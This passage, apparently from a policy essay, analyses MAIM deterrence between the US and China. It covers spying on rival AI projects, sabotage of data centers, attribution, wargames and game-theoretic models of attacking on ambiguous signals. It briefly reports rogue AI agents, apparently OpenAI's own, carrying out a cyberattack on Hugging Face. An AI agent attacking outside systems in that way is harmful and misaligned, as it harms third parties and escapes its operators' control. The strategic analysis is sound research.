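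These documents show who is responsible but not how much they see. CAISI's work is the part the public can see, and it has been uneven. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, by a former State Department official, reports that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but that the government then held the results for months because the Commerce Department's leaders could not decide what to do with them. CAISI's assessment of Kimi K3, by contrast, came out a week after the model.

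American companies are another source, because Chinese developers use their chips, clouds and models and so leave records with them. Just Security reports that Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has said Moonshot used advanced chips both directly and through data centers in Thailand. The public cannot check this claim, but if it is true, somebody in Washington knew roughly where a private Chinese company had been computing. American companies will become a less useful source as export controls push Chinese companies towards Huawei's chips.

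### A stockpile of chips

AI Frontiers describes how Washington could misread what it sees. In its scenario, China stockpiles advanced chips for a nationwide cloud computing service, and American analysts conclude that it is surging ahead. Washington activates its plans for sabotage, and China may retaliate.

The example is close to actual Chinese policy. In 2022 the government approved a national network of computing hubs that would let inland data centers serve the crowded coast. One of its ten clusters is at Horinger, where Huawei built the data center that Epoch AI studied.

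Suppose Beijing bought another 500,000 chips for this network. Investigators would find front companies, because even a harmless Chinese buyer has to get around American export rules. Satellites would show new buildings and substations in several provinces, and Chinese officials would be closely involved because the state was paying. All of this would also fit a secret superintelligence project, but even if four agencies each reported a worrying sign, their agreement would be very weak evidence that such a project existed.

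Analysts would do better to look for evidence that fits only one of the two explanations. A cloud service has to advertise prices and sign up customers, and an American agency could rent some of its chips through a front company. A cloud service also has less need for the expensive high-speed links that join thousands of chips for a single training run. If leading researchers from rival companies all stopped publishing and moved to one site, that would be more worrying than the chip purchases. But a cloud service gets customers only after it opens, perhaps two years after the chips are bought, and officials who feared a recursion might not wait that long.

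### The two views compared

| Channel | Beijing looking at American companies | Washington looking at Chinese companies | Better view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released models | Can query most of the best ones | Can download many of the best ones | Washington |
| Company reports | Detailed, including some internal use of AI | Good technical papers, little on internal use | Beijing |
| Data centers | Satellites, public permits, grid filings | Satellites, few public permits | Beijing |
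| Chips | Suppliers' sales figures | Export records, smuggling cases | Unclear |
| Business records | Little, as American developers rarely depend on Chinese suppliers | Logs of American chip, cloud and AI companies | Washington |
| Press and former staff | Frequent leaks, open job market | Censored press, limits on travel | Beijing |
| Hacking | Weak company defences | Skilled agencies, unknown defences | Probably Beijing |
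| Insiders | Many employees, little screening | Close surveillance, past losses of sources | Beijing |

The last column is a judgement, and secret successes on either side could change it. Washington seems to have a better view of China's finished models than Beijing has of American ones, while Beijing seems to see more of its rival's work in progress, where a recursion would be visible.

The state that sees its rival's AI projects more clearly can deter them more strongly. Suppose, using invented figures, that Beijing would sabotage 80 per cent of American recursions and 10 per cent of harmless American projects, while Washington, seeing less, would sabotage 50 per cent of Chinese recursions and 30 per cent of harmless Chinese projects. Starting a recursion would then add 70 percentage points to an American company's risk of sabotage but only 20 to a Chinese company's. American developers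 would have a much stronger reason to hold back than Chinese developers, and Washington would probably respond by tightening security at its own companies until Beijing could see no better than Washington could.

Secrecy also puts China at risk, because in this example its harmless projects are three times as likely to be attacked by mistake. Beijing could lower that risk by letting its companies keep publishing. For now the imbalance may matter less than it seems, since American companies have more compute and better models and are more likely to reach a recursion first. It would matter more if China caught up after it had stopped releasing its best work.

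Russia, a third country watching rival AI projects, has a weak AI programme but capable hackers. In January 2024 Microsoft, then OpenAI's main partner, disclosed that a Russian state group had read the email of some of its senior leaders. Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage a rival, because it cannot otherwise compete in AI. It would also have few AI data centers to lose if the rival retaliated. But Russia has fewer experts who have built such systems, so its intelligence services might misjudge what they stole. If Russia covertly damaged an American training run, Washington might well blame China.

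## The dispute over ambiguous signals

Critics and defenders of MAIM agree that rival states will see each other's AI projects imperfectly. The critics think threatening sabotage on such evidence makes war more likely. The defenders blame the danger on the race to superintelligence itself, and argue that a threat can deter even when nobody knows exactly what would trigger sabotage.

### The pre-emptive spiral

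In his AI Frontiers critique of MAIM, Jason Ross Arnold describes four obstacles to observing a rival. Chips and data centers are unreliable measures of progress, as DeepSeek showed. Progress may come in bursts too quick for an intelligence service to follow. The work is spread across many companies, including at least a dozen American frontier model developers and others in allied countries, such as Mistral in France. Finally, spying can itself cause a crisis, especially if the watched state spreads false information to make its AI look weaker than it is.

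Such deception would spoil evidence that is fairly good today. A company such as DeepSeek normally gains nothing by exaggerating how far behind it is, but it would have a strong reason to if looking dangerous could get its data centers attacked.

Arnold worries most about a government that has signs of a rival's breakthrough but no proof. It can wait for better information and risk permanent defeat, or attack and risk retaliation. If its leaders think defeat would be worse than war, they will lean towards attacking. Each side also knows that the other is reasoning this way, which gives both a motive to strike first.

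Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) had made a similar argument five months earlier in a RAND paper, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. They expected a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" because it would be so hard to know when a rival's project had become dangerous. Mazarr later repeated the passage in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, adding that intelligence on a rival's progress is unlikely to be reliable enough to justify starting a war.

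Hendrycks and Khoja accept that attacks based on poor intelligence are a danger, but say that any race to superintelligence would create it. Russia, for example, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. They argue that MAIM makes this less likely by giving governments milder options and a reason to talk about their limits.

Hendrycks and Khoja are right that a frightened government can attack without a doctrine. But a doctrine affects what governments prepare, and an ambiguous report is more likely to end in sabotage if officials already have a plan, hidden access to the rival's data centers and a public promise to act. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with an unrestrained race, whereas Mazarr compares it with a world in which both governments have promised not to attack. His alternative is safer if both governments would keep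 that promise, which nobody can know in advance.

Arnold's spiral also doesn't explain how sabotaging a rival would protect a state's own project. In a nuclear standoff, striking first can help because it may destroy the weapons that the enemy would use in reply, but wrecking a rival's data centers leaves its missiles and hackers intact. A commenter defending MAIM under Wildeford and Delaney's essay makes this point, asking why sabotage of one project should protect another. A state can protect its own project better by finishing it quickly, since, as Mazarr notes, a state that reached superintelligence before the attack came could probably prevent it. The leader therefore has reason to work quickly and in secret, and the state behind has reason to attack before the leader finishes.

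### Seven conditions for deterrence

In the MIRI critique, David Abecassis tests MAIM against seven conditions for successful deterrence. The table lists his doubts alongside replies from Hendrycks and Khoja, some of which they addressed to other critics.

| Condition | Abecassis's doubt about MAIM | The defenders' answer |
|---|---|---|
| The unwanted act requires crossing the red line | Ordinary progress can lead to the same capabilities | An intelligence recursion is a specific activity |
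| The deterring state can monitor the line | Outsiders may not recognise a recursion in time | It should take months to years |
| The state can communicate the line clearly | The proposal does not define it precisely | Vague lines can deter, and talks can clarify them |
| The state is able to carry out the threat | Sabotage probably only delays a project | Data centers are exposed and chip supplies fragile |
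| The state is willing to carry it out | Open attacks risk escalation | Attitudes will change as leaders grasp the danger |
| The threatened cost exceeds the gain | A delay is a small price for world dominance | The threat can still push a rival towards safer methods |
| The rival responds to costs and benefits | Fear or ambition may override caution | No state would race at all costs against a strong response |

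The ability to monitor the line matters most, because several of the other conditions are of little use without it. A government may have skilled hackers and be willing to use them, but if it cannot tell who has crossed the line, every large developer faces much the same threat. Abecassis uses the example of American efforts to deter a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The United States leaves its response to an invasion uncertain, but both sides would easily recognise an invasion.

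Hendrycks and Khoja also answer an objection from Rehman and colleagues, that a state may as well continue its AI programme and hope to avoid sabotage, because abandoning the programme would lose it just as surely. The objection is persuasive if the threat covers all advanced AI, but weaker if the threat covers only a recursion, because a company that kept people in charge of its research could keep its data centers and customers. The company would get that benefit, however, only if the government making the threat could tell that it had obeyed.

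The two sides also disagree about how much damage sabotage could do. Mazarr says neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Epoch AI's map suggests that an attacker might need to hit fewer, since the 99 sites on it, most of them American, hold an estimated 45 per cent of the world's AI compute. But by the same estimate, more than half of the world's compute would survive even if an attacker destroyed all 99.

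Wildeford and Delaney doubt that governments would be willing to attack at all. Training AI is a normal business activity, while firing missiles at data centers is far outside accepted behaviour. Jacob Stokes suggested that the United States might bomb Chinese data centers as a last resort, and in September 2026 a German headline in WinFuture called this a "crazy proposal" (*Irrer Vorschlag*, 2026). Hendrycks and Khoja reply that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Norms can change, but this one would have to change before a recursion, and leaders would need to be very confident about a danger that no one has yet seen.

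### Whether a vague line can deter

Hendrycks and Khoja give examples of threats that work without exact limits. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have not said how destructive the attack would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. Laws often require people to act "reasonably" without defining the word. Delaney adds that no one knows exactly what a Russian aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that no one would ever shoot.

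In these examples, the uncertainty is mostly about how a government will respond. An operator knows when its power grid has failed, and radar can show that an aircraft has crossed a border. A government can leave its response unclear because it expects to know what its rival has done. With AI projects, the rival's actions may be uncertain too, since supervised and unsupervised agents look much the same from outside.

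A developer that is unsure how harshly a foreign state would punish a recursion can avoid the risk by not starting one. This protects it much less if it doubts that the state can recognise a recursion, because the state might punish it by mistake. The developer might then give up profitable and harmless work to stay far from anything that could look like a recursion, or it might decide that it would be a suspect anyway and start one.

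The legal comparison has a similar weakness. When a court decides whether a driver behaved reasonably, it hears evidence from both sides after the event, and a higher court can correct its mistakes. Under MAIM, the rival state judges the project in secret, before any harm has happened, and carries out any sabotage itself.

The power grid example can even count against MAIM. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, in which the United States said it might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. If that vague threat keeps China from attacking the power grid, it could also keep China from attacking the data centers and power plants on which American AI depends, in which case strategic ambiguity would protect the AI project instead of deterring it.

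Hendrycks and Khoja agree that a threat to attack any state that reached artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be too vague to influence anyone, and they expect governments to refine their red lines through continuing talks. Those talks could settle what counts as a recursion, but governments would still need other evidence to tell whether one was under way.

### Sabotage as a message

If talks fail, Hendrycks and Khoja say, a state can use early sabotage to signal that a rival has crossed a line. Delaney agrees, arguing that China would probably start low on the escalation ladder, with cyberattacks and small-scale damage, which would leave time to negotiate. Sabotage might also be more convincing than a verbal threat. He notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that came to nothing, so American officials could mistake a serious threat for a bluff.

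Sabotage only works as a signal, though, if the victim notices and understands it, and covert sabotage works best when the victim does neither. If the attackers had revealed Stuxnet, Iran could have disconnected the centrifuges at once.

Abecassis thinks AI developers might well notice interference, because they monitor their training runs closely. They would still have to distinguish it from the faults that occur in any system with thousands of chips. If a developer had 20 serious unexplained failures in a year and a foreign state caused one more, an engineer with no other information would put the chance that any particular failure was sabotage at 1 in 21, or about 5 per cent. Even if the engineers found malicious code, they might not know which of the company's many projects had provoked the attack.

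The attacker could explain itself in a private diplomatic message, but it would have to name the activity that alarmed it, which could expose the spy or hacked system that revealed the activity. Without that source, the attacker might be unable to see whether the developer had stopped. An open attack avoids being mistaken for an accident, but pressures the victim's government to retaliate in public.

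States can also misread overt attacks. According to Delaney, China does not seem to have long-range missiles that the United States could recognise in flight as non-nuclear. The United States might therefore mistake a Chinese strike meant to destroy one data center for the start of a nuclear war.

Another reason to begin with mild sabotage, Hendrycks and Khoja argue, is that a rival that responds by hardening its data centers and refusing to negotiate confirms that its intentions are hostile. But almost any company would improve its security after an attack, whatever it was building. Anthropic tightened its checks after the alleged distillation campaigns, which shows only that it wanted to protect its models. The attacker could easily take a defensive reaction to its own sabotage as proof that it had been right to attack.

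### Whether attribution matters

Hendrycks and Khoja claim that MAIM does not depend on attribution, and they are right about the developer. A company that expects sabotage to ruin its training run has less reason to start it, whether the saboteurs would be Chinese or Russian.

Attribution can also deter the saboteur. Without it, a state can attack on weak evidence, or to help its own companies, at little risk. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the race between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting against the other, although both would gain from cooperating. In the simplest version, cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the two states end up sabotaging each other. Adding powerful new weapons or the possibility of pre-emptive strikes makes the situation less stable.

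A table with invented scores shows how such a game works. The first number in each pair is the American result.

| | China holds back | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| United States sabotages | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever China does, the United States gains one point by choosing sabotage, and the same is true for China. Now suppose that a victim who identifies the saboteur can impose a punishment worth 4 points, and does so with probability q. Sabotage pays only if:

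4q < 1, or q < 0.25

With these scores, a one-in-four chance of being caught is enough to remove the advantage of sabotage. If attacks are almost untraceable, both states will carry them out even when neither is building anything dangerous. Sabotage then no longer works as a penalty for dangerous projects, because a state can't prevent it by avoiding them.

Wildeford and Delaney worry that advanced AI could make attribution harder by imitating another country's coding style and methods. A defender of the paper objects in the comments that missile strikes, at least, are easy to trace. Cyberattacks and covert damage are harder to trace. RAND ran seven two-hour games between June 2025 and April 2026, in which players acting as American policymakers faced a Chinese influence campaign that led to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare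 Games* reports that the players struggled to decide in time who was responsible and how to respond. They had difficulty telling protest, foreign influence, hacking and physical attack apart.

The culprit might not be a state. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* describes another exercise, in which players had to recommend a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and identifying the attacker emerged as a key need. The attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI took days to trace to its own agents, was a small real example. If the victim had been a Chinese laboratory during a crisis, Beijing might have spent those days planning to retaliate against Washington.

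### Evidence from tabletop exercises

Since no state is known to have sabotaged a rival's AI project, researchers have used games to explore how governments might behave. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) introduces Breakwater, a game about when the United States or China might use cyberattacks or military force to slow the other's progress. The game is also meant to explore how beliefs about the speed of AI development affect leaders' willingness to take risks, and what makes the competition more or less stable. The report presents initial observations and hypotheses from early plays, which do not measure the probability of an attack.

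Players in older games have shown some relevant behaviour. In Intelligence Rising, usually four teams play governments and technology companies racing to build advanced AI. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that governments that think they are falling behind sometimes take military action to stop the leader from deploying a transformative system. The game's developers say this concern has grown over time. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that players in its exercises favoured more aggressive responses if they believed the first state to build advanced AI would gain a lasting advantage.

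Abecassis describes a less dramatic pattern in the exercises he knows, where the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret and both continued their own more slowly. Even unrestricted cyberattacks or missile strikes had not halted AI development in the exercises he had seen, though he warns that his sample is small. This outcome fits neither side's theory very well, because the threat of sabotage didn't deter the projects and the sabotage didn't start an uncontrolled war. Constant low-level attacks would also make poor signals, since a developer attacked every month would learn little from another attack.

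Games like these are weak evidence about real governments. In the War on the Rocks article *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) point out that researchers usually run a wargame only a few times and cannot control for differences between players. Games also encourage players to act, whereas real officials often do nothing. This is a serious bias when the question is whether a government would attack. The organisers of RAND's Infinite Potential exercises also supply the opening scenario, so the exercises can show how players handle a crisis but not whether real intelligence services would have detected it.

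### What Delaney's 25 per cent measures

Delaney tries to weigh these arguments together in his estimate of about 25 per cent, mentioned earlier. He multiplies his probabilities that China would expect to lose nearly all its power (70 per cent), that it would respond with effective sabotage (60 per cent) and that the United States would then back down (60 per cent). By losing nearly all its power, he means that the Communist Party would be ousted or that China would cease to be a great power.

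The result is the probability that sabotage and the fear of war slow American AI development. Delaney treats whether MAIM would be stable for years as a separate question that depends on verification. The result also doesn't fully cover the case MAIM's defenders hope for, in which the threat works so well that China never has to attack, because his second figure requires an actual delay from sabotage, even though his conclusion mentions threats as well as attacks.

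The estimate is sensitive to small changes in the three judgements. Raising each by ten percentage points gives 39 per cent, and lowering each by ten gives 15 per cent. One reader who commented on the review estimated about 60 per cent when he included milder sabotage, which he thought China was very likely to try, but only about 17 per cent for extreme attacks. Another doubted that China's leaders would ever be confident enough of the danger to risk a war. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what counts as MAIM and how Chinese leaders think, which better satellite pictures would not resolve.

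### What the critics would do instead

Abecassis would move the red line back to the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, where outsiders are more likely to see a violation. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and to make their infrastructure and societies resilient enough that neither fears sudden defeat. Martin and Kelly (2026) also favour mutual restraint, but in AI development itself. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, they argue that this restraint is the rational choice for each state. RAND's resilience strategy of April 2026, by Frelinger and Mueller, would protect the American AI industry against disruption and develop defences against whatever AI-enabled weapons an adversary might build, without slowing AI or trying to win the race.

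Resilience makes intelligence errors less dangerous, because a government that can survive a rival's breakthrough has less need to attack on a doubtful report. But it also makes such errors more common. Mazarr recommends learning as much as possible about Chinese AI while hiding and dispersing parts of the American system, and if China did the same, both countries would see less. He accepts this partly because he expects superintelligence to arrive through many small, uneven steps, with no single moment when one state could dominate the other. If a recursion instead produced a decisive lead within months, the lagging state might find out too late for its resilience to help. Abecassis's earlier line would give more warning in that case, but both countries would have to give up some of AI's benefits long before anyone could prove the danger was real.

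## The decision to attack on a noisy signal

Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices, can make the dispute over ambiguous signals more precise. The small model below uses invented numbers, so its percentages do not estimate any real risk. Published models, many of them about nuclear weapons, help show which of its results hold under other assumptions.

The model has two players, a developer and a watcher. The developer, a state together with its AI companies, either starts a destabilizing AI project or holds back. The watcher, a rival state, cannot see which. Its monitoring either raises an alarm or stays silent, and the watcher then decides whether to attack.

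### How far to believe an alarm

Suppose that, before any alarm, the watcher thinks there is a 5 per cent chance the developer has started a dangerous project. Its monitoring has a hit rate of 80 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent. That false-alarm rate is generous, since the four combined sources in the earlier example raised nearly twice as many false alarms.

In 1,000 such situations, 50 projects would be dangerous and the monitoring would raise an alarm for 40 of them. It would also raise an alarm for 95 of the 950 harmless ones. Only 40 of the 135 alarms would be true. With p for the prior probability, h for the hit rate and f for the false-alarm rate:

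chance that an alarm is true = p × h ÷ (p × h + (1 − p) × f) = 0.04 ÷ 0.135 = 30 per cent

If the monitoring stays silent, the chance of a dangerous project falls to 10 in 865, or 1.2 per cent.

An attack costs the watcher C = 10, which covers retaliation, lost trade and the risk of war. If the project is dangerous, the attack stops it with probability s = 0.5. A dangerous project that succeeds costs the watcher L = 100. The watcher gains from attacking if:

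chance that the alarm is true × s × L > C

chance that the alarm is true > C ÷ (s × L) = 10 ÷ 50 = 20 per cent

The watcher attacks even though it knows that 70 per cent of its alarms are false, because the 30 per cent that are real exceed the 20 per cent needed to justify an attack. This serves its interests, since attacking on 135 alarms would cost it 1,350 and avoid losses of 2,000 on average. Most of the harm from its errors would fall on the developers of the 95 harmless projects, and the watcher takes their losses into account only if they can retaliate.

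### What the developer has to fear

The developer gains G if a dangerous project succeeds and loses K if the watcher attacks. Suppose it expects the watcher to attack on every alarm and never without one. Its average results are then:

starting the project: (1 − h × s) × G − h × K

holding back: −f × K

It holds back if:

(h − f) × K > (1 − h × s) × G

With the numbers above, this condition becomes 0.7K > 0.6G, so the developer's loss from an attack has to be at least 0.86 times what it could gain from success. If the false-alarm rate rises from 10 to 50 per cent, the condition becomes 0.3K > 0.6G. The loss then has to be at least twice the gain, so the watcher has to threaten more than double the damage it did before. If the gain is lasting dominance over other states, it is hard to see how losing some data centers could be twice as large a loss.

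More false alarms also make the watcher less willing to attack. If the watcher still put the prior at 5 per cent and the false-alarm rate were 50 per cent, only 40 of 515 alarms would be true. That is 8 per cent, well below the 20 per cent that justifies an attack. The watcher would therefore do nothing, and a developer that understood this would have no reason to hold back.

### Why perfect deterrence undoes itself

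The prior depends on what developers choose to do, so it cannot stay fixed at 5 per cent. Suppose deterrence works so well that nobody starts a dangerous project. Every alarm is then false, and a watcher that knows this has no reason to attack. Once it stops attacking, developers can start dangerous projects without being attacked. As they do, alarms become believable again and the watcher goes back to attacking.

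Neither side has a reason to change its behaviour only when both are exactly indifferent between their options. Game theorists call this a mixed equilibrium. The watcher is indifferent when 20 per cent of alarms are true:

p × 0.8 ÷ (p × 0.8 + (1 − p) × 0.1) = 0.2, which gives p = 3 per cent

The developer is indifferent when the watcher attacks on a certain share of alarms. With G = 10 and K = 20, that share is:

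G ÷ ((h − f) × K + h × s × G) = 10 ÷ (14 + 4) = 56 per cent

The percentages are easier to understand as each side's uncertainty about the other, since no government would decide at random whether to bomb a data center. A developer does not know whether its rival's current leaders would act on a worrying report, and those leaders do not know how reckless the developer is.

In this equilibrium, a harsher attack does not reduce the number of dangerous projects. If K doubles to 40, developers still start them 3 per cent of the time, but the watcher needs to attack on only 31 per cent of alarms to hold them to that rate. Reducing the watcher's downside from attacking does lower the number. If C falls from 10 to 5, the share of developers that start a dangerous project falls to 1.4 per cent, because the watcher will act on weaker evidence. This supports the MAIM proponents' interest in mild sabotage,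 provided that it is as likely to stop a project as harsher kinds, which is doubtful.

Better monitoring reduces the number of mistaken attacks but not their share of all attacks. Unless the monitoring never raises a false alarm, four out of five attacks strike harmless projects, because developers adjust until 20 per cent of alarms are true. The next table keeps the hit rate at 80 per cent and varies the false-alarm rate.

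| False-alarm rate | Developers that start a dangerous project | Alarms that lead to an attack | Risk of attack for a harmless developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 3 per cent | 56 per cent | 6 per cent |
| 30 per cent | 9 per cent | 71 per cent | 21 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 14 per cent | 100 per cent | 50 per cent |

As monitoring gets worse, holding back protects a developer less, so the watcher has to attack more often to have the same deterrent effect. Above 50 per cent, even attacking on every alarm would not stop developers from starting.

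The watcher would do better if it could commit in advance to attacking on every alarm. At a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, all developers would then hold back, and the watcher would lose only through mistaken attacks, an average of 1 per round, compared with 3 in the mixed equilibrium. But keeping that commitment would mean continuing to attack developers it knew to be harmless, so its rivals might reasonably doubt that it would.

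A much worse outcome is also possible with the same numbers. If the watcher attacks whether or not it has an alarm, a developer gains nothing by holding back. It may as well start a dangerous project, which survives half of all attacks. If every developer starts one, the watcher is right to attack without waiting for an alarm. The watcher then loses 60 on average instead of 3, and the developer loses 15 instead of about 1. Somewhat better monitoring would not change this, because a watcher that is sure everyone is racing will assume that its monitoring missed a project whenever there is no alarm. This outcome looks much like Arnold's pre-emptive spiral, and in the model it results more from what each side expects of the other than from poor intelligence.

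### More watchers and more years

Several states might watch the same developer. If three watchers each have a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent and make their errors independently, the chance that a harmless project sets off at least one false alarm is:

1 − 0.9³ = 27 per cent

Having more watchers also strengthens deterrence. If three states each attack on their own alarms, a dangerous project has only a 22 per cent chance (0.6³) of escaping attack, compared with 60 per cent if one state is watching. A single intelligence service can reduce false alarms by waiting for two of its sources to agree, but rival states cannot do this unless they share what they know. If they all rely on the same satellite pictures or the same leaked story, their false alarms will tend to coincide, which lowers the 27 per cent chance of at least one false alarm but could lead to several attacks at once.

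Each watcher may also prefer to leave the attack to someone else. If the other two can be expected to act on their alarms, a dangerous project has a 36 per cent chance of getting past them, so the third watcher's attack saves only 18 on average instead of 50. That watcher would need to be 56 per cent sure the project is dangerous before attacking, but its alarm makes it only 30 per cent sure, so nobody attacks if all three reason this way.

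Harvey Dam's *First Attack, Final Offensive* (2026) considers what happens when a state does not know who else is watching. It starts from the science-fiction "Dark Forest" argument that a civilization should attack any other as soon as it finds one. In the paper's model, an agent that wants to survive as long as possible has located another and must decide whether to strike it, work with it or do neither. In one example the other agent is a known aggressor, and striking it raises the expected survival time from 1.91 to 2.63 steps out of three. The advice to strike is safe under any belief about unseen agents only if the chance that one of them acts is at most 44.5 per cent. That limit is always below half, and it falls to 3.9 per cent when 200 steps follow the first instead of two.

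The reason is that an unseen agent might punish a striker and help an agent that had stayed peaceful. Above the limit, striking is the worse choice under some possible beliefs but the better choice under others, so the theorem does not show that striking is usually wrong. In the case of AI, the unseen agent could be a third state with its own secret project. That state would benefit if the two leading countries wrecked each other's data centers.

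The risk from false alarms accumulates over time. If each round of the illustrative model lasts a year, a harmless developer with a 6 per cent annual risk of attack has a 16 per cent chance of being attacked at least once in three years and a 44 per cent chance in ten. Sarah Kreps makes a similar argument in the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). She sees the greatest danger in a long period when states are unsure of each other's capabilities, so a faster and more open race might be more stable. Miles Brundage, also in the collection, argues that speed is itself dangerous because it leads companies and countries to neglect safety. The model supports Kreps only if the error rates stay the same, but a faster race would give intelligence services less time to check each alarm, which might raise their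 false-alarm rate.

### Models of suspected weapons programmes

The published model closest to the illustration is in *Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder* (Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2017). One country decides whether to build a nuclear bomb, and its enemy decides whether to destroy the facilities. The enemy's intelligence is right with the same probability whether or not there is a bomb, and both countries know that probability. The enemy would rather destroy a bomb than tolerate it, but would rather not attack a country that has none.

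A builder that has no bomb can also open its facilities to prove it, an option the illustration leaves out. Opening would do little harm to some governments, while others would rather suffer an attack than submit, and the enemy does not know which kind it faces. Jelnov and colleagues give Saddam Hussein as an example of a leader whom opening would have seriously harmed, since admitting that he had no banned weapons would have weakened him at home and in the Arab world.

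They find that less accurate intelligence makes the enemy more willing to attack, and highly accurate intelligence makes it more cautious. This holds even when the intelligence indicates a bomb. The table above shows the same pattern in a simpler setting. In their model, worse intelligence never makes the builder less likely to build, and over a considerable range it makes building more likely.

Their most disturbing result is that an enemy may attack a country that has built no bomb but refuses inspection, even when the enemy's intelligence correctly reports that there is no bomb. The enemy knows that its intelligence is fallible, so a reassuring report reduces its suspicion without ending it. The same can happen in *Confronting an Enemy with Unknown Preferences* (Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2018), where the country may even want the attack because it would bring support at home and abroad.

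AI companies probably have a strong reason to refuse inspections, because an inspector would see their trade secrets. A refusal would therefore be weak evidence that a company was hiding a dangerous project.

Two of the model's assumptions fit AI less well. In the model, the builder cannot affect the signal its choice produces, but an AI developer can disperse its chips, hide its agents' work or feed false information to a spy. Jelnov and colleagues also treat a country as having a bomb if it is within a year or two of getting one, but an intelligence recursion might begin and end within that time.

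They contrast their result with an earlier model by Baliga and Sjöström, in which ambiguity makes a country less likely to build. In that model, the enemy that can be swayed wants to attack only while the country has no weapon, since a finished weapon deters it. A country can therefore gain some protection by seeming armed, without paying to build a weapon. Both models could apply to AI at different times. Before a recursion succeeds, a developer wants to look harmless. But if MAIM's proponents are right that success would let a developer withstand any attack, one close to success might instead claim to have already succeeded.

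Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, ask when a large change in the balance of power leads to war. They distinguish changes caused by economic growth from those caused by a state's investment in arms. If rivals can see the investment perfectly, the threat of a preventive war deters it and peace holds. If they can't, a state may be tempted to arm in secret until it is too late for them to stop it. Its rivals know this and may attack without conclusive evidence that it is arming.

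The illustration gives the same answer when its monitoring is perfect. With a hit rate of 100 per cent and no false alarms, every alarm is true, so the watcher will believe it even if nobody has started a dangerous project before. Deterrence then no longer undermines itself, provided that the developer's loss from an attack is more than half of G. Any chance of a false alarm brings back the mixed equilibrium, but if false alarms are very rare, so are dangerous projects and mistaken attacks. A result about perfect visibility doesn't show how close to perfect the monitoring has to be for MAIM to work, which is the practical question.

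AI also blurs the distinction that Debs and Monteiro draw. Starting a recursion is a deliberate investment, which a threat might deter. But the growth in chips and capabilities that makes a recursion possible comes largely from ordinary business, which companies are unlikely to give up just because a foreign state might feel threatened.

*Peaceful Uncertainty* offers a more reassuring model. Standard theories of preventive war assume that states know how power will shift, but in this model they have to estimate it from past and present capabilities. Fear of future weakness can still cause war, but less often than in the standard models. If leaders doubted that a recursion would bring dominance, they would have less reason to attack. However, past capabilities may be a poor guide to a process that is dangerous because it could suddenly speed up.

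*Hedging for Better Bets* models a declining state that does not know whether a rising one is hostile. If the declining state applies limited pressure short of war, the rising state has less to gain from pretending to be friendly. The rising state's cooperation then becomes better evidence of good intentions, and can persuade the declining state not to attack even when a large shift in power is coming. Export controls or mild sabotage might work this way. But the rising state needs time to show how it behaves, and an intelligence recursion lasting a few months would allow little.

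### Racing despite a shared catastrophe

David Tan's model of the AI race leaves sabotage out altogether. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026), two states compete to deploy AGI. The first to do so pays an investment cost I. With probability π its system is safe and it wins a prize V, of which the loser gets a share S. Otherwise both states suffer a catastrophe that costs each of them D:

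leader's result = (1 − S) × π × V − (1 − π) × D − I

follower's result = S × π × V − (1 − π) × D

The catastrophe appears in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares leading with following. A state prefers to lead whenever V is greater than:

I ÷ (π × (1 − 2S))

In a winner-takes-all race (S = 0) with π = 0.8, I = 10 and D = 100 (illustrative values, not Tan's), each state will race once the prize exceeds 12.5, but deployment is worth its risks to the leader only if the prize exceeds 37.5. Tan calls the gap between the two values the "suicide region", because states in it deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so. A worse catastrophe widens the gap. If D rises to 1,000, the break-even prize rises to 262.5, but the states still race once the prize exceeds 12.5.

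A state that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's has even more reason to hurry. If it thinks its own system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and the rival's only 70 per cent, then with a catastrophe of size D = 100 it will race however small the prize. A larger catastrophe gives such a state more reason to go first, because it thinks the rival's system is more likely to cause one.

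The cancellation depends on the assumption that if one state does not deploy now, the other will. If each could rely on the other to wait, waiting would avoid the catastrophe, and the size of the catastrophe would again affect the decision. Tan acknowledges that a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon finds stable cooperation when the expected harm from losing control exceeds the advantage of going first. He says the results differ because their players choose before the race begins, while his are already in it.

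Tan expects reliable monitoring to have opposite effects at different stages. Early on, it would reassure each state that the other was far from success, so both could take time over safety. Near the end, the state behind would learn that it was about to lose and might deploy an unsafe system in desperation. He argues this informally and does not derive it from the equations, but it is a serious problem for MAIM, which requires its most accurate intelligence at that stage. Under MAIM, the losing state could sabotage the leader instead of deploying its own system. That might be less dangerous, but a clear view of a rival's project would still have provoked an attack.

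Tan proposes sharing the prize, because a state that expects a reasonable share after losing has less reason to rush. In the example above, giving the loser 40 per cent would raise the racing threshold from 12.5 to 62.5, the point at which deployment benefits the two states combined.

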